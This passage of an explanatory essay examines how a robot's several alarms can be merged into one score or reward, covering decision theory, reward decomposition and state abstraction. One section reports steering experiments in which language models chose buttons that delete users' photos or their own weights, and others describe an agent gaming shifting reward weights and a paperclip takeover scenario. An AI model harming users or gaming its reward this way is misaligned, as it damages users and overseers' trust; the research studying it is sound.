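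Under the best policy, predators caused most of the simulated deaths, but the risk of starvation still strongly influenced the threshold. Robots may likewise rarely run out of charge because they recharge early, so finding few stranded robots in the records doesn't show that the battery alarm is unimportant.

### The probability of losing the robot

Suppose the inspection robot has a low battery and a worn joint, and is working where nobody can recover it, so the owner loses the robot if the battery runs out or the joint fails. The robot can continue its inspection, drive up a steep ramp to the charger, or stop. Driving up the ramp strains the joint. Stopping protects it, but the computer and sensors keep draining the battery.

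If the two failures are independent, the robot survives only by avoiding both. With a stranding probability of s and a joint failure probability of j, the probability of loss is

L = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − j)

| Action | Stranding | Joint failure | Loss of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.216 |
| Drive to the charger | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.109 |
| Stop | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Driving to the charger is the best choice, even though it carries the highest risk of joint failure. The designer did not have to choose any weights. Under the formula, driving to the charger remains best until the risk of joint failure on the ramp reaches about 21%.

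Adding the two risks would have given 0.22, 0.11 and 0.60, which are nearly the same numbers. A plain sum is therefore a good merging rule when every alarm is a small probability of the same loss. It fails for larger probabilities because it double-counts the cases where both failures happen. Two independent risks of 0.6 add up to 1.2, but the actual probability of loss is 0.84. If the designer rescales each probability p as −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, the sum ranks the options correctly however large the probabilities are.

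Real failures are often not independent. A worn joint may draw more current, so it is more likely to fail on the same trips that drain the battery. The combined risk of loss is the maximum of the two probabilities if the failures overlap as much as possible, and their sum if they never happen together. The risk is therefore between 0.20 and 0.22 for continuing and between 0.10 and 0.11 for driving to the charger, so the choice stays the same.

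Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them, and an exact formula doesn't protect against an event that the designer left out. Suppose the designer forgot that another robot occupies the charger on one trip in five, and that the inspection robot then runs out of charge while it waits. The stranding risk of going to the charger is about 0.21 instead of 0.01, and the risk of loss is about 0.29, so continuing would be better.

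### Scores for actions and scores for states

Each of the three loss probabilities belongs to a different action the robot could take from the same state, but an urgency score describes only the state. Two robots with identical alarms get the same urgency score under every merging rule, even if one is near a working charger and the other is near a broken one. Driving to the charger is a good idea only for the first robot.

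To calculate the probability of loss, the software needs a model of what each action would lead to. It can then choose the action with the lowest risk, so arbitration no longer requires an urgency score. The designer could still use the lowest of the three numbers, 0.109, as a score for the state. An operator could see from it how much danger remains if the robot acts well, but not which action achieves that. The score would also be a poor measure of time pressure. A robot that faces a risk of 0.110 if it continues and 0.109 if it recharges would get the same score, but it has hardly any reason to hurry.

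A drive function might serve as an approximation when no such model exists. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme and colleagues argue that the properties of drive functions are compatible with survival probability curves. But drive functions with very different exponents can meet this requirement, so only data on actual failures could show which exponent comes closest to the real risk.

### Injury and the missing exchange rate

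Battery and damage warnings can both be expressed as a probability of losing the robot, because stranding and joint failure have the same consequence. Injury to a person is a different kind of consequence, and how much it should weigh against losing a robot cannot be determined from measurements of the robot.

Suppose the probability of injuring someone is 0.0001 if the robot continues, 0.001 if it drives through a busy hall to the charger, and 0 if it stops. Let k be the number of lost robots that count as much as one injury. The expected harm, measured in robots, is 0.216 + 0.0001k for continuing, 0.109 + 0.001k for driving to the charger, and 0.60 for stopping.

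| Value of k | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below about 119 | Drive to the charger |
| About 119 to 3,840 | Continue |
| Above 3,840 | Stop |

Each of the three actions is right for some value of k. Better sensors would improve the probabilities but would not determine k, so someone has to choose it.

Economists set exchange rates of this kind. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that a permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans. The estimate assumes that people maximize their expected well-being over a lifetime, so it is based on what longer life is worth to the people who would live it. It gives weaker support to a robot's owner, who would be trading a worker's safety against the owner's own property.

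### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Decision theory has a more general argument for one number. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what a person's preferences must be like for a single number per outcome to represent them. Their theory concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theorem with four axioms:

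- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

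A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so utility is an interval scale in Stevens's terms.

We can use continuity to find the missing exchange rate. Let A be an hour in which nothing goes wrong, B the loss of the robot, and C an injury to a person. An owner would probably rather lose the robot than accept a one-in-ten chance of an injury, but might accept a one-in-a-billion chance to save the robot. By continuity, there must be a break-even probability in between. If it is 1 in 1,000, and we set the utility of A to 0 and B to −1, then the utility of C is −1,000. So k is 1,000, and the robot in the example above should continue.

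Some owners would say that no chance of injury, however small, is worth taking to save a robot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows why this preference breaks continuity. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any gamble that might lead to it is worse than every safe option. The gamble becomes better than some of those options only when the probability of that outcome is exactly zero, so there is no break-even point at which it is equally good.

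In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but presumably they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Likewise, anyone who lets a heavy robot move among people accepts a small risk of injury. These examples show that people often make trades they say they reject, but not that they are wrong to want a strict priority. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms correspond to a list of utilities compared in order of priority.

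Independence has critics too. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Replacing a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both of the first options gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice each time. No utility function can reproduce both preferences. A plant manager who would pay extra to reduce the risk of injury from 1% to zero, but not from 34% to 33%, has similar preferences.

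The theorem doesn't determine the exchange rate or imply that utility is a weighted sum of alarms. A utility function can treat an alarm at 0.9 as far more than three times as bad as one at 0.3. Designers can therefore accept all four axioms and still reject every common merging formula.

### From utility to reward

A learning agent receives its reward one step at a time, so it needs more than a utility for the final outcome. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true of a goal for this to hold. They represent a goal as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

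If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, a suitable reward always exists, namely the change in utility that each step produces. The homeostatic reward β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) has this form, with the negative of the drive as the utility. But in general the change in utility depends on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Bowling and colleagues therefore looked for the conditions under which a reward can depend only on the latest step. They proved that the four axioms plus a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, are both necessary and sufficient. Under the fifth axiom, placing the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t). This factor is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which futures are being compared. The utility of a history that starts with step t and continues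 with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t.

A goal can easily fail this condition. Suppose the designer wants a robot arm to keep lifting loads normally but rest after an overload. An overload then reverses the preference between lifting and resting, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. The problem disappears if the robot observes the temperature of its joint, because lifting with a hot joint and lifting with a cool one are then different steps, and the designer can give them different rewards. So how well a single reward works may depend on whether the observations include whatever matters about the past.

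### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to recognize pebbles, study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a company. They acknowledged that agents may have several objectives, but held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

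Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that intelligent agents need a separate reward for each objective. They argue that a weighted sum can't select compromises like the middle aisle, but this limit doesn't apply to the maximum or the drive function, which also produce a single number. They also argue that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. That is correct, but it matters only to designers who want such an order and are willing to give up continuity.

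Their appeal to biology is less convincing. They argue that an animal could not merge pain and hunger into one reward because pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. But the model by Higginson and colleagues includes both an attack that kills in one step and starvation that develops over many, and a single death rate is enough to choose between foraging and resting. The timing of each danger affects the probability of dying, so it is already reflected in the death rate.

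The practical arguments of Vamplew and colleagues are stronger. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once, so it can adapt almost immediately if its owner's priorities change. An agent that has seen only the total has no record of the individual rewards. Separate rewards also help investigators find out which trade-off the agent made after an accident, and they can help an agent recognize a trade-off that its training never covered. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down safely or ask a person to decide.

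They also object that the pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. A separate reward for safety would reduce this danger only if it measured the relevant harm, and designers can overlook a harm however many rewards they use.

An agent with ten rewards still has to choose one action. If its choices satisfy the four axioms, a single utility function describes them, even if nobody has written it down. The main reason to keep the rewards separate is therefore to record each one and let people inspect and change the exchange rates between them.

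Others object that some goals have no exchange rate at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, develop this objection for living things and argue that two of the axioms fail.

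They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers, which survive in different ways. This seems right, but it matters little for an inspection robot, which only has to compare its own possible actions.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument against independence is more relevant. They concede that having several drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed drive function combines the drives into one number, and a designer can include the context in the state if their importance varies with it. But they argue that bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive works more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximize. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. If the budget applies to the average risk, the best policy may be to choose at random, for instance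 by foraging half the time. Maximizing a single expected reward never requires random choice, so no such reward can fully represent this goal.

Whether a lethal limit causes this problem depends on how the designer states the goal. "Minimize the probability of death" gives a single number to minimize, which fully accounts for starvation. "Gather as much food as possible while keeping the probability of death below 1%" adds a constraint, which can violate independence. The designer of the inspection robot could write either rule for the same battery, so a failure limit doesn't by itself rule out a single reward.

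### Do brains use a common currency?

If animals manage hunger, thirst and danger with one internal value signal, that would at least show that a common unit can work in a complex body. In *Pleasure the common currency*, the physiologist Cabanac (1992) proposed that pleasure is that signal. He reasoned that an animal must rank conflicting needs, and that ranking them requires a common measure.

Brain studies provide some support for a shared value signal. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) reports that a few brain areas appear to encode the values of different rewards on a common scale. Its meta-analysis identified part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, as the main one.

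Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain computes values at all in many of these situations. They propose that it learns directly which action to take, much as a reinforcement learning program can adjust its policy without estimating the value of each option. Brain activity that tracks the value of a drink might then reflect a growing tendency to reach for it. They argue that little of the evidence for value signals rules out this and other explanations, so researchers should establish that an animal is assigning values before looking for where it does so.

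There is also evidence against a single signal. Hamidi and Deacon cite findings from 2024 and 2025 that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, and that several independent pathways carry reward information from the body to the dopamine system. In psychology, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* similarly proposes that no universal scale exists and that people compare options only in terms of specific values, which depend on their current goals and condition.

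Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may represent something like a common currency, but point out that its exchange rates vary with hunger and thirst. They consider this a problem for any account based on a single objective, but a drive function still produces one number even though its rates vary in the same way. The more serious challenge is that the brain may have no common-currency signal.

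Even if that turned out to be true, McNamara and Houston's currency could still explain what animals do. A biologist can use expected reproduction to work out which behavior natural selection favors, even if the animal never calculates it. The simulated animal in *Fatness and fitness* follows a simple rule about its reserves and never computes its probability of death. The researchers used the death rate to find the best threshold for that rule. Similarly, a robot designer can take a policy that responds to the separate alarms, use the probability of loss to test and adjust it in simulation, and then install it.

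## Can anyone tell from the score what is wrong?

In state A the inspection robot should drive to its charger, and in state C it should stop. Both states contain the same four alarm values in a different order, so every merging rule that treats the alarms alike gives both states the same score. An operator who sees only that score can't tell a low battery from a person standing 20 centimeters outside the safety limit.

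Unequal weights separate A from C, but they give other states the same score. If the person alarm has a weight of 10, state A scores 2.1. A robot that hardly needs to do anything also scores 2.1 if the nearest person is 3.14 meters away and its other three alarms are at 0.1. Any continuous formula that turns four independently varying alarms into one number gives some different states the same score, so a designer can only choose which states tie.

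### What the number leaves out

An operator would want to know which alarm is high, how soon it will reach its limit, whether the harm is reversible, whether the sensor is right, and which action would help. Displaying the four alarms separately shows only which one is high. The designer already discarded most of the other information by scaling each reading to a number between 0 and 1.

Time is the clearest example. If a full battery lasts five hours, the charge in state A takes about 25 minutes to fall from 23.5% to the 15% limit. In state C, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers the last 20 centimeters in an eighth of a second. Both alarms read 0.9, but the robot has about 12,000 times as long to respond to the battery.

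The harms also differ in how permanent they are. An injury can't be undone, but someone can carry a robot with a flat battery to the charger. The harm from a full disk depends on the software. It is a nuisance if the robot stops recording until someone clears the disk, but a permanent loss if the robot overwrites old inspection data.

Sensor reliability is harder to include because designers may be tempted to combine it with the alarm value. Suppose the laser scanner is dirty and is rated half as reliable as usual, so the software halves its alarm. A value of 0.45 can then mean a reliable reading of a person 2.6 meters away or a less reliable reading of a person 1.7 meters away. The robot can continue slowly in the first case, but in the second it should stop until it has checked. A separate reliability value for each sensor would distinguish the two cases.

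Finally, which action would help can depend on the robot's surroundings, such as whether the charger works, and the alarms don't cover those.

### When the loss matters

Dropping information does no harm if having it would not have changed what anyone did. Reinforcement learning researchers make this idea precise using *state abstraction*, a rule that treats several states as one. A policy that receives only the urgency score uses such a rule because it must respond the same way to every state that scores 1.2.

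Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the abstractions that earlier researchers had proposed into five types. They differ in what states must have in common before an agent may treat them as one. From the strictest to the loosest, the states must share:

- the rewards of every action and its chances of leading to each group of states
- the long-run value of every action under every policy
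- the long-run value of every action when the agent acts optimally afterward
- the best action and its long-run value
- the best action only

States A and C fail even the loosest requirement. To see what this costs, suppose the two responses have the following expected costs, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Cost in state A | Cost in state C |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the charger | 1 | 100 |
| Stop | 20 | 0 |

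An agent that can tell the states apart gets a penalty of 1 in state A and 0 in state C. An agent that sees only the score must choose one response for both. If the two states are equally common, its best choice is to stop, which gives an average penalty of 10 and leaves it out of charge whenever it is in state A. If state C makes up less than about 16% of cases, its best choice is to drive, so it drives toward people whenever it is in state C. The rarer the danger is in training, the more likely the agent is to learn the response that ignores it. More training doesn't help, because the agent has already found the best policy for what it can see.

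An agent that remembers recent scores may be able to tell some alarms apart by how fast the score rises. The battery alarm rises over hours, while a person walking toward the robot can raise the person alarm from 0 to 0.9 in just over a second, so the agent could learn to treat a sudden jump as a person. But this would fail whenever another alarm rises as quickly, for example because a joint jams, so memory is a poor substitute for showing the agent the person alarm.

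Giving two states the same score can cause trouble even when they have the same best action. Suppose one robot is in state A and another has a battery alarm of 0.6 and three other alarms at 0.2. Both score 1.2 under the sum and both should recharge, but the robot in state A is much closer to running out of charge. Li and colleagues showed that a standard learning method can settle on a poor policy when grouped states share only their best action. This happens because earlier decisions depend on how good the later states are. Whether a robot should inspect one more machine depends on which of these two states it will end up in, but an agent that sees only the score learns a blend of their values.

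Few states are identical in every relevant way, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) examines grouping states that are only similar. If the optimal long-run value of each action varies by at most ε within a group, the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best one, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 200ε, though the actual loss may be far smaller. The result supports merging states whose action values are nearly equal, but it gives no useful guarantee for A and C, where the penalty for driving differs by 99.

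The score can still serve as a reward for an agent that sees all four alarms. Suppose the reward is the fall in the plain sum. In state A, a full recharge takes the battery alarm from 0.9 to 0 and earns 0.9. In state C, the same recharge earns only 0.1, and the agent loses 0.1 if the person alarm rises to its limit on the way. Stopping until the person has left earns 0.9. The agent can therefore learn to drive in state A and stop in state C, even though the states have equal scores.

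### Dividing a score among its causes

A designer who wants to keep one number on the screen can add an explanation of where it came from. *Attribution* means dividing a score among its causes, for example by giving each alarm a percentage. The percentages depend on the merging rule and on the method of dividing. One method uses each alarm's share of the total, and another measures how far the score would fall if that alarm went to 0. For the battery in state A, they give the following results:

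| Merging rule | Share of the total | Fall in the score if the battery alarm went to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 75% | 75% |
| Maximum | 100% | 89% |
| Drive function, n = 4, m = 2 | 99.95% of the summed fourth powers | 98% |

All of these figures describe the same robot, and each is correct for its formula. In the "75% battery" figure, the other 25% comes from three alarms that are barely above zero, but an operator might reasonably read it as a sign of a second problem.

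The sum has the advantage that both methods agree, whereas under the maximum they can disagree completely. In state B, all four alarms are at 0.3, so lowering any one of them to 0 leaves the score unchanged, and by the second method no alarm matters. A common fix is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages each alarm's effect over every possible order of adding the alarms. It gives every alarm 25% in state B, but in state A it gives the battery 92% under the maximum, which differs from the earlier figures for the same condition.

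Attribution also shows which alarms raised the score, but not the fault that caused them. In the earlier example of a humanoid with a blocked arm, if the score were the sum of the battery and damage signals, 41% of it would come from the battery signal, although recharging would not free the arm.

If the score is a plain sum, a reader can calculate every alarm from the score and the percentages. A score of 1.2 with 75% from the battery means a battery alarm of 0.9. A complete attribution therefore takes up as much of the screen as the alarms would, and it is harder to read, because an alarm's percentage can fall while the alarm is rising. If the battery alarm in state A rose from 0.9 to 1 and the person alarm rose to 0.8, the battery's share would drop from 75% to 50%.

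### Explaining an action rather than a state

An operator often wants to know why the robot did something. The state's score can't answer that, because the reason lies in how the chosen action compares with the alternatives. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed *reward decomposition* as a way to explain such choices. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes it, the designer splits the reward into meaningful parts, and the agent learns a separate long-run value for each part. The value of an action is then

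Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

where Q₁ is the reward of the first kind that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and so on. For the parts to add up correctly, each must assume that the agent follows its actual policy afterward, rather than the best policy for that kind of reward alone.

Suppose the robot in state A drives to the charger, where it also uploads its data, and the operator asks why it didn't continue inspecting. The learned values might look like this:

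| Part of the reward | Drive to the charger | Continue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | −0.5 | −6.0 | +5.5 |
| Joint damage | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Storage | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Person too close | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | −4.0 | −8.5 | +4.5 |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two explanations that build on such a table. A *reward difference explanation* is the last column, which shows what the robot gained and gave up by choosing one action over the other. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 1.5, so the battery's advantage of 5.5 is enough on its own. If that advantage were only 1.2, the explanation would also have to include storage.

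The last column also shows the operator that the robot accepted more risk to people in exchange for battery charge, which a merged score would have hidden. The operator can now object and ask the designer to change the weights.

However, the method needs a reward that is a sum of parts. This can be a fall in the plain sum, or a fall in the drive function when the root m is 1. When m is 2, the effect of one alarm's improvement on the score depends on the other alarms, so there is no unique way to divide the reward among the alarms. The maximum has the same problem. A designer who wants a serious alarm to suppress minor ones therefore has to accept less clear explanations.

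Long-run values still leave out timing. A battery value of −6 could come from a mild shortage that lasts for hours or a severe one in two minutes. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, address this by predicting the outcome the agent expects at each future step after an action. For the inspection robot, a forecast could show that continuing would bring the battery to its limit after 25 minutes. The researchers compare forecasts for the chosen action and its alternatives, so an operator could see what would happen and when.

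There is less evidence that any of this helps people. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested reward charts with 124 non-experts, who studied an agent in a simple strategy game. Only those who saw both the charts and maps of what the agent had focused on understood it significantly better than those given no explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* reports two user studies that combined the charts with short summaries of an agent's behavior at decisive moments. The charts were more useful than the summaries for working out the agent's priorities, but the summaries added to people's understanding when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

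These studies measured understanding, but a plant operator also has limited time to act on the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that reward-based explanations may help laypeople but need further steps before anyone can act on them. One possible step is to put the explanation into words. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to explanations drawn from a robot's learned values. Researchers still use the basic method, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) recommends it for agents that manage radio networks.

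### A signal that nobody designed

All the scores so far come from formulas, so anyone with the code can find out what goes into them. A signal that forms inside a neural network during training has no written definition, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it measures. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026; third version, October 2026) studied such a signal in language models. The researchers extracted the signal from the models, and nobody designed the models to use it as an urgency score, but the study is still a good test of whether a one-dimensional signal measures what its label suggests.

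A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates. Tagliabue and colleagues recorded these numbers for 100 sentences about pain and 100 control sentences. The pain sentences covered physical pain, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The controls covered fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They subtracted the control average from the pain average, then removed the patterns that explained half of the variation among the controls. The result is a *direction*, and a new text's score is how far its numbers extend along it.

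The researchers found such a direction in all 25 models they tried, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. A random pain sentence scored higher than a random control sentence 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The direction also looked distinct from fear and negative emotion, with similarities of 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical. But when the researchers built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences only, those similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. So how distinct "pain" looks depends on the sentences used for comparison, much as the battery's percentage depends on the merging rule.

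The scores of whole conversations fit the label less well. Conversations in which someone insulted or manipulated the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, while those in which a user was suffering scored 0.60 below. Users describing physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, produced the lowest score of all 21 categories, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the signal concerns harm to the model itself, but they acknowledge that it might instead track whoever is about to speak. Salvaggio (2026) favors this second explanation in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*. Under either explanation, an operator who took the label literally would misread the score.

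The researchers tested what the signal does by adding the direction to the models' internal numbers, a technique called *steering*. Given neutral prompts about putting receipts in a drawer or filling in a form, the steered models wrote about being worthless and a failure, but almost never mentioned bodily pain.

The main experiment offered steered models a choice between two buttons with written descriptions. It used versions of the Qwen 2.5 model that the researchers had first trained to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. In one set of tests, the harmful button offered nothing in return. Pressing it would erase the user's photos or the weights (learned parameters) of a language model, either the steered model itself or another one. Steered models still chose this button in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% for unsteered models. The version with 32 billion parameters gave these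 results:

| Harmful choice and its alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

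The columns for random, fear and sadness directions are controls. If the researchers had compared pain only with no steering, they could not have separated the effect of the pain direction from the effect of disturbing the model. If they had offered only the button that does nothing, sadness would have looked almost as strong as pain. The designer of a robot's learned health score could run a similar test by introducing one fault at a time and checking whether the score also rises for faults it isn't supposed to measure.

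A signal labelled "pain" should also make an agent try to end the pain, but this one did not. When one button was described as giving relief with no drawback and the other as doing nothing, steered models chose relief less often than unsteered ones, 56% against 86%. Adding relief to the harmful button's description did not make the model more likely to choose it either. The model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the description mentioned only the deletion, and 55% of the time when it also mentioned relief from the model's pain. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore conclude that steering stops models from avoiding harm more than it makes them try to escape.

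According to Salvaggio, the first version of the paper by Tagliabue and colleagues argued that models would harm users to relieve simulated pain, and headlines with that claim stayed online after the researchers had removed it. Independent researchers contributed to the correction. In September 2026, Allchin and colleagues replicated and extended the button experiment in *Steering, not relief-seeking*. Tagliabue and colleagues report that this replication reached the same conclusion as their revised paper.

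Even "disrupts harm avoidance" may be too general. When the researchers asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It seems biased toward that button without preferring harm. The effect also depends on the steering strength. At half the original strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the original, they depended on which button came first. Without steering, a high reading did not predict harmful choices. In 560 trials across 140 conversations in which users insulted or manipulated the model, it never chose the harmful button.

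*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated the button task on two Qwen models and confirmed much of this pattern. The larger model, with the original researchers' extra training, chose the photos over the lamp in 83% of trials under pain and 16% under sadness. Ferrara also found that button order strongly affected choices in an earlier set of tests that promised relief. The larger model without the extra training deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when the harmful button was described first, and in 9% when it was described second. Part of the apparent response to harm is therefore a preference for the first option.

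Ferrara then tried asking the model what was wrong instead of reading the signal from outside. The larger model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with the pain direction added, though a simple statistical classifier could still distinguish pain from sadness in the model's internal numbers at least 98% of the time. After additional training, three models correctly named the added state on every task that Ferrara had held back for testing.

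That success did not extend to states missing from the training. When Ferrara trained the smaller Qwen model to report six directions, including pain but not sadness, the model reported sadness as pain in every trial. It reported anger, also left out of training, as fear in 70% of trials. A robot trained on examples to name its faults could similarly report a new fault as the most similar one from its training.

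## Does an agent learn better from one merged signal or from separate ones?

A designer can merge an agent's alarms into one reward, or give each alarm its own reward and its own learner and then combine the learners' estimates. In the most direct comparison, separate learners needed less random exploration and coped better when one internal variable got stuck at an abnormal value. But the evidence comes from simulations by one research group, and the merging formula may account for some of the difference. Separate learners also still require merging, but at a later step, when the agent has to choose a single action.

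### What an agent learns from a fall in drive

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is the fall in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, when the scaling constant is 1. A rise in drive gives a negative reward.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and ends at 0, with all variables at their set points. Every drive value in between appears twice in the sum of rewards, with a plus sign in one step and a minus sign in the step before. Collecting these terms gives

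total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so if the discount γ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives.

The table shows how discounting affects three plans. The drive is the plain sum of the inspection robot's four alarms, and in every plan it starts at 1.0 and ends at 0.

| Plan | Drive at each step | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
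|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the problem early | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Fix the problem late | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Come close to failure first | 1.0, 3.0, 3.0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

Without discounting, the reward for repairing damage exactly cancels the penalty for causing it, so the near-failure doesn't lower the agent's total reward. Keramati and Gutkin concluded that an agent must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offered this as a reason animals discount them.

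The original proof covers only sequences that end at the set point. Laurencon and colleagues note that the original theory also treats the internal state as fixed while the agent does nothing, so the agent could reach its set point once and then stop acting, whereas a real battery keeps draining. If a training episode ends after T steps with drive remaining, the total reward also contains the term −γᵀ⁻¹D_T. With γ at 0.99, this gives the final drive 100 times the weight it would have in the discounted sum. A robot that trains in episodes of fixed length and can observe the time might learn to rush to the charger just before each episode ends. For a robot that runs indefinitely, the extra term shrinks to zero if the drive has an upper limit.

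The result also fails if the agent misjudges how an action will affect it. Keramati and Gutkin modeled overeating by adding a constant bonus to the reward for tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, a bonus b raises the effective set point by b/(2K), where K is the amount each helping adds. A bonus for charging would have the same effect on a robot. If its set point is 80% charge and it gets a bonus of 0.02 for each charging step that adds 10 percentage points, it behaves as if its set point were 90%.

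Even when all the conditions hold, the proof doesn't show that the drive function is a good one. It applies equally to a drive function that gives very little weight to a person's safety.

Keramati and Gutkin also asked whether an agent could learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. They simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move its internal state by one unit per step. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. A long random run in one direction is unlikely, and each step away from the set point brings a penalty that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. This protection depends on small, reversible steps. It could help a robot learn to manage its battery, but it wouldn't be enough for a robot arm that can injure someone in a single movement.

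### Priorities that change over time

The fixed weights in a merged reward are a problem if the agent's circumstances change. Konidaris and Barto addressed this in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* with a system that adjusts the priorities of a robot's drives during its lifetime. Existing methods for learning from several rewards can then balance the drives' separate signals. A robot whose charger has moved to the far end of the plant could give its battery a higher priority without a designer having to change the weights.

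If priorities change over time, however, the penalty for a rise in an alarm can fail to cancel the reward for an equal fall. Suppose the designer multiplies each change in the battery alarm by the battery's current weight. The robot lets the alarm rise by 0.5 while the weight is 1, for a penalty of 0.5. It then recharges while the weight is 2, for a reward of 1. The battery is back where it started, but the robot has a net reward of 0.5. If the robot can influence its own weights, it may learn to repeat this cycle. The designer can prevent this by computing the weighted drive before and after each step, so that a rise in the weight also counts as a rise in drive.

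An agent can also learn about each type of reward separately and apply the weights only afterwards. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that a simple circuit in the brain's basal ganglia does this, combining the results according to the body's current state. When such an animal becomes thirsty, it can give more weight to what it already knows about water. An agent with one merged reward can also learn to look for water when it is thirsty, provided it observes its thirst, but it needs enough experience of being thirsty in different places.

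### One learner against four

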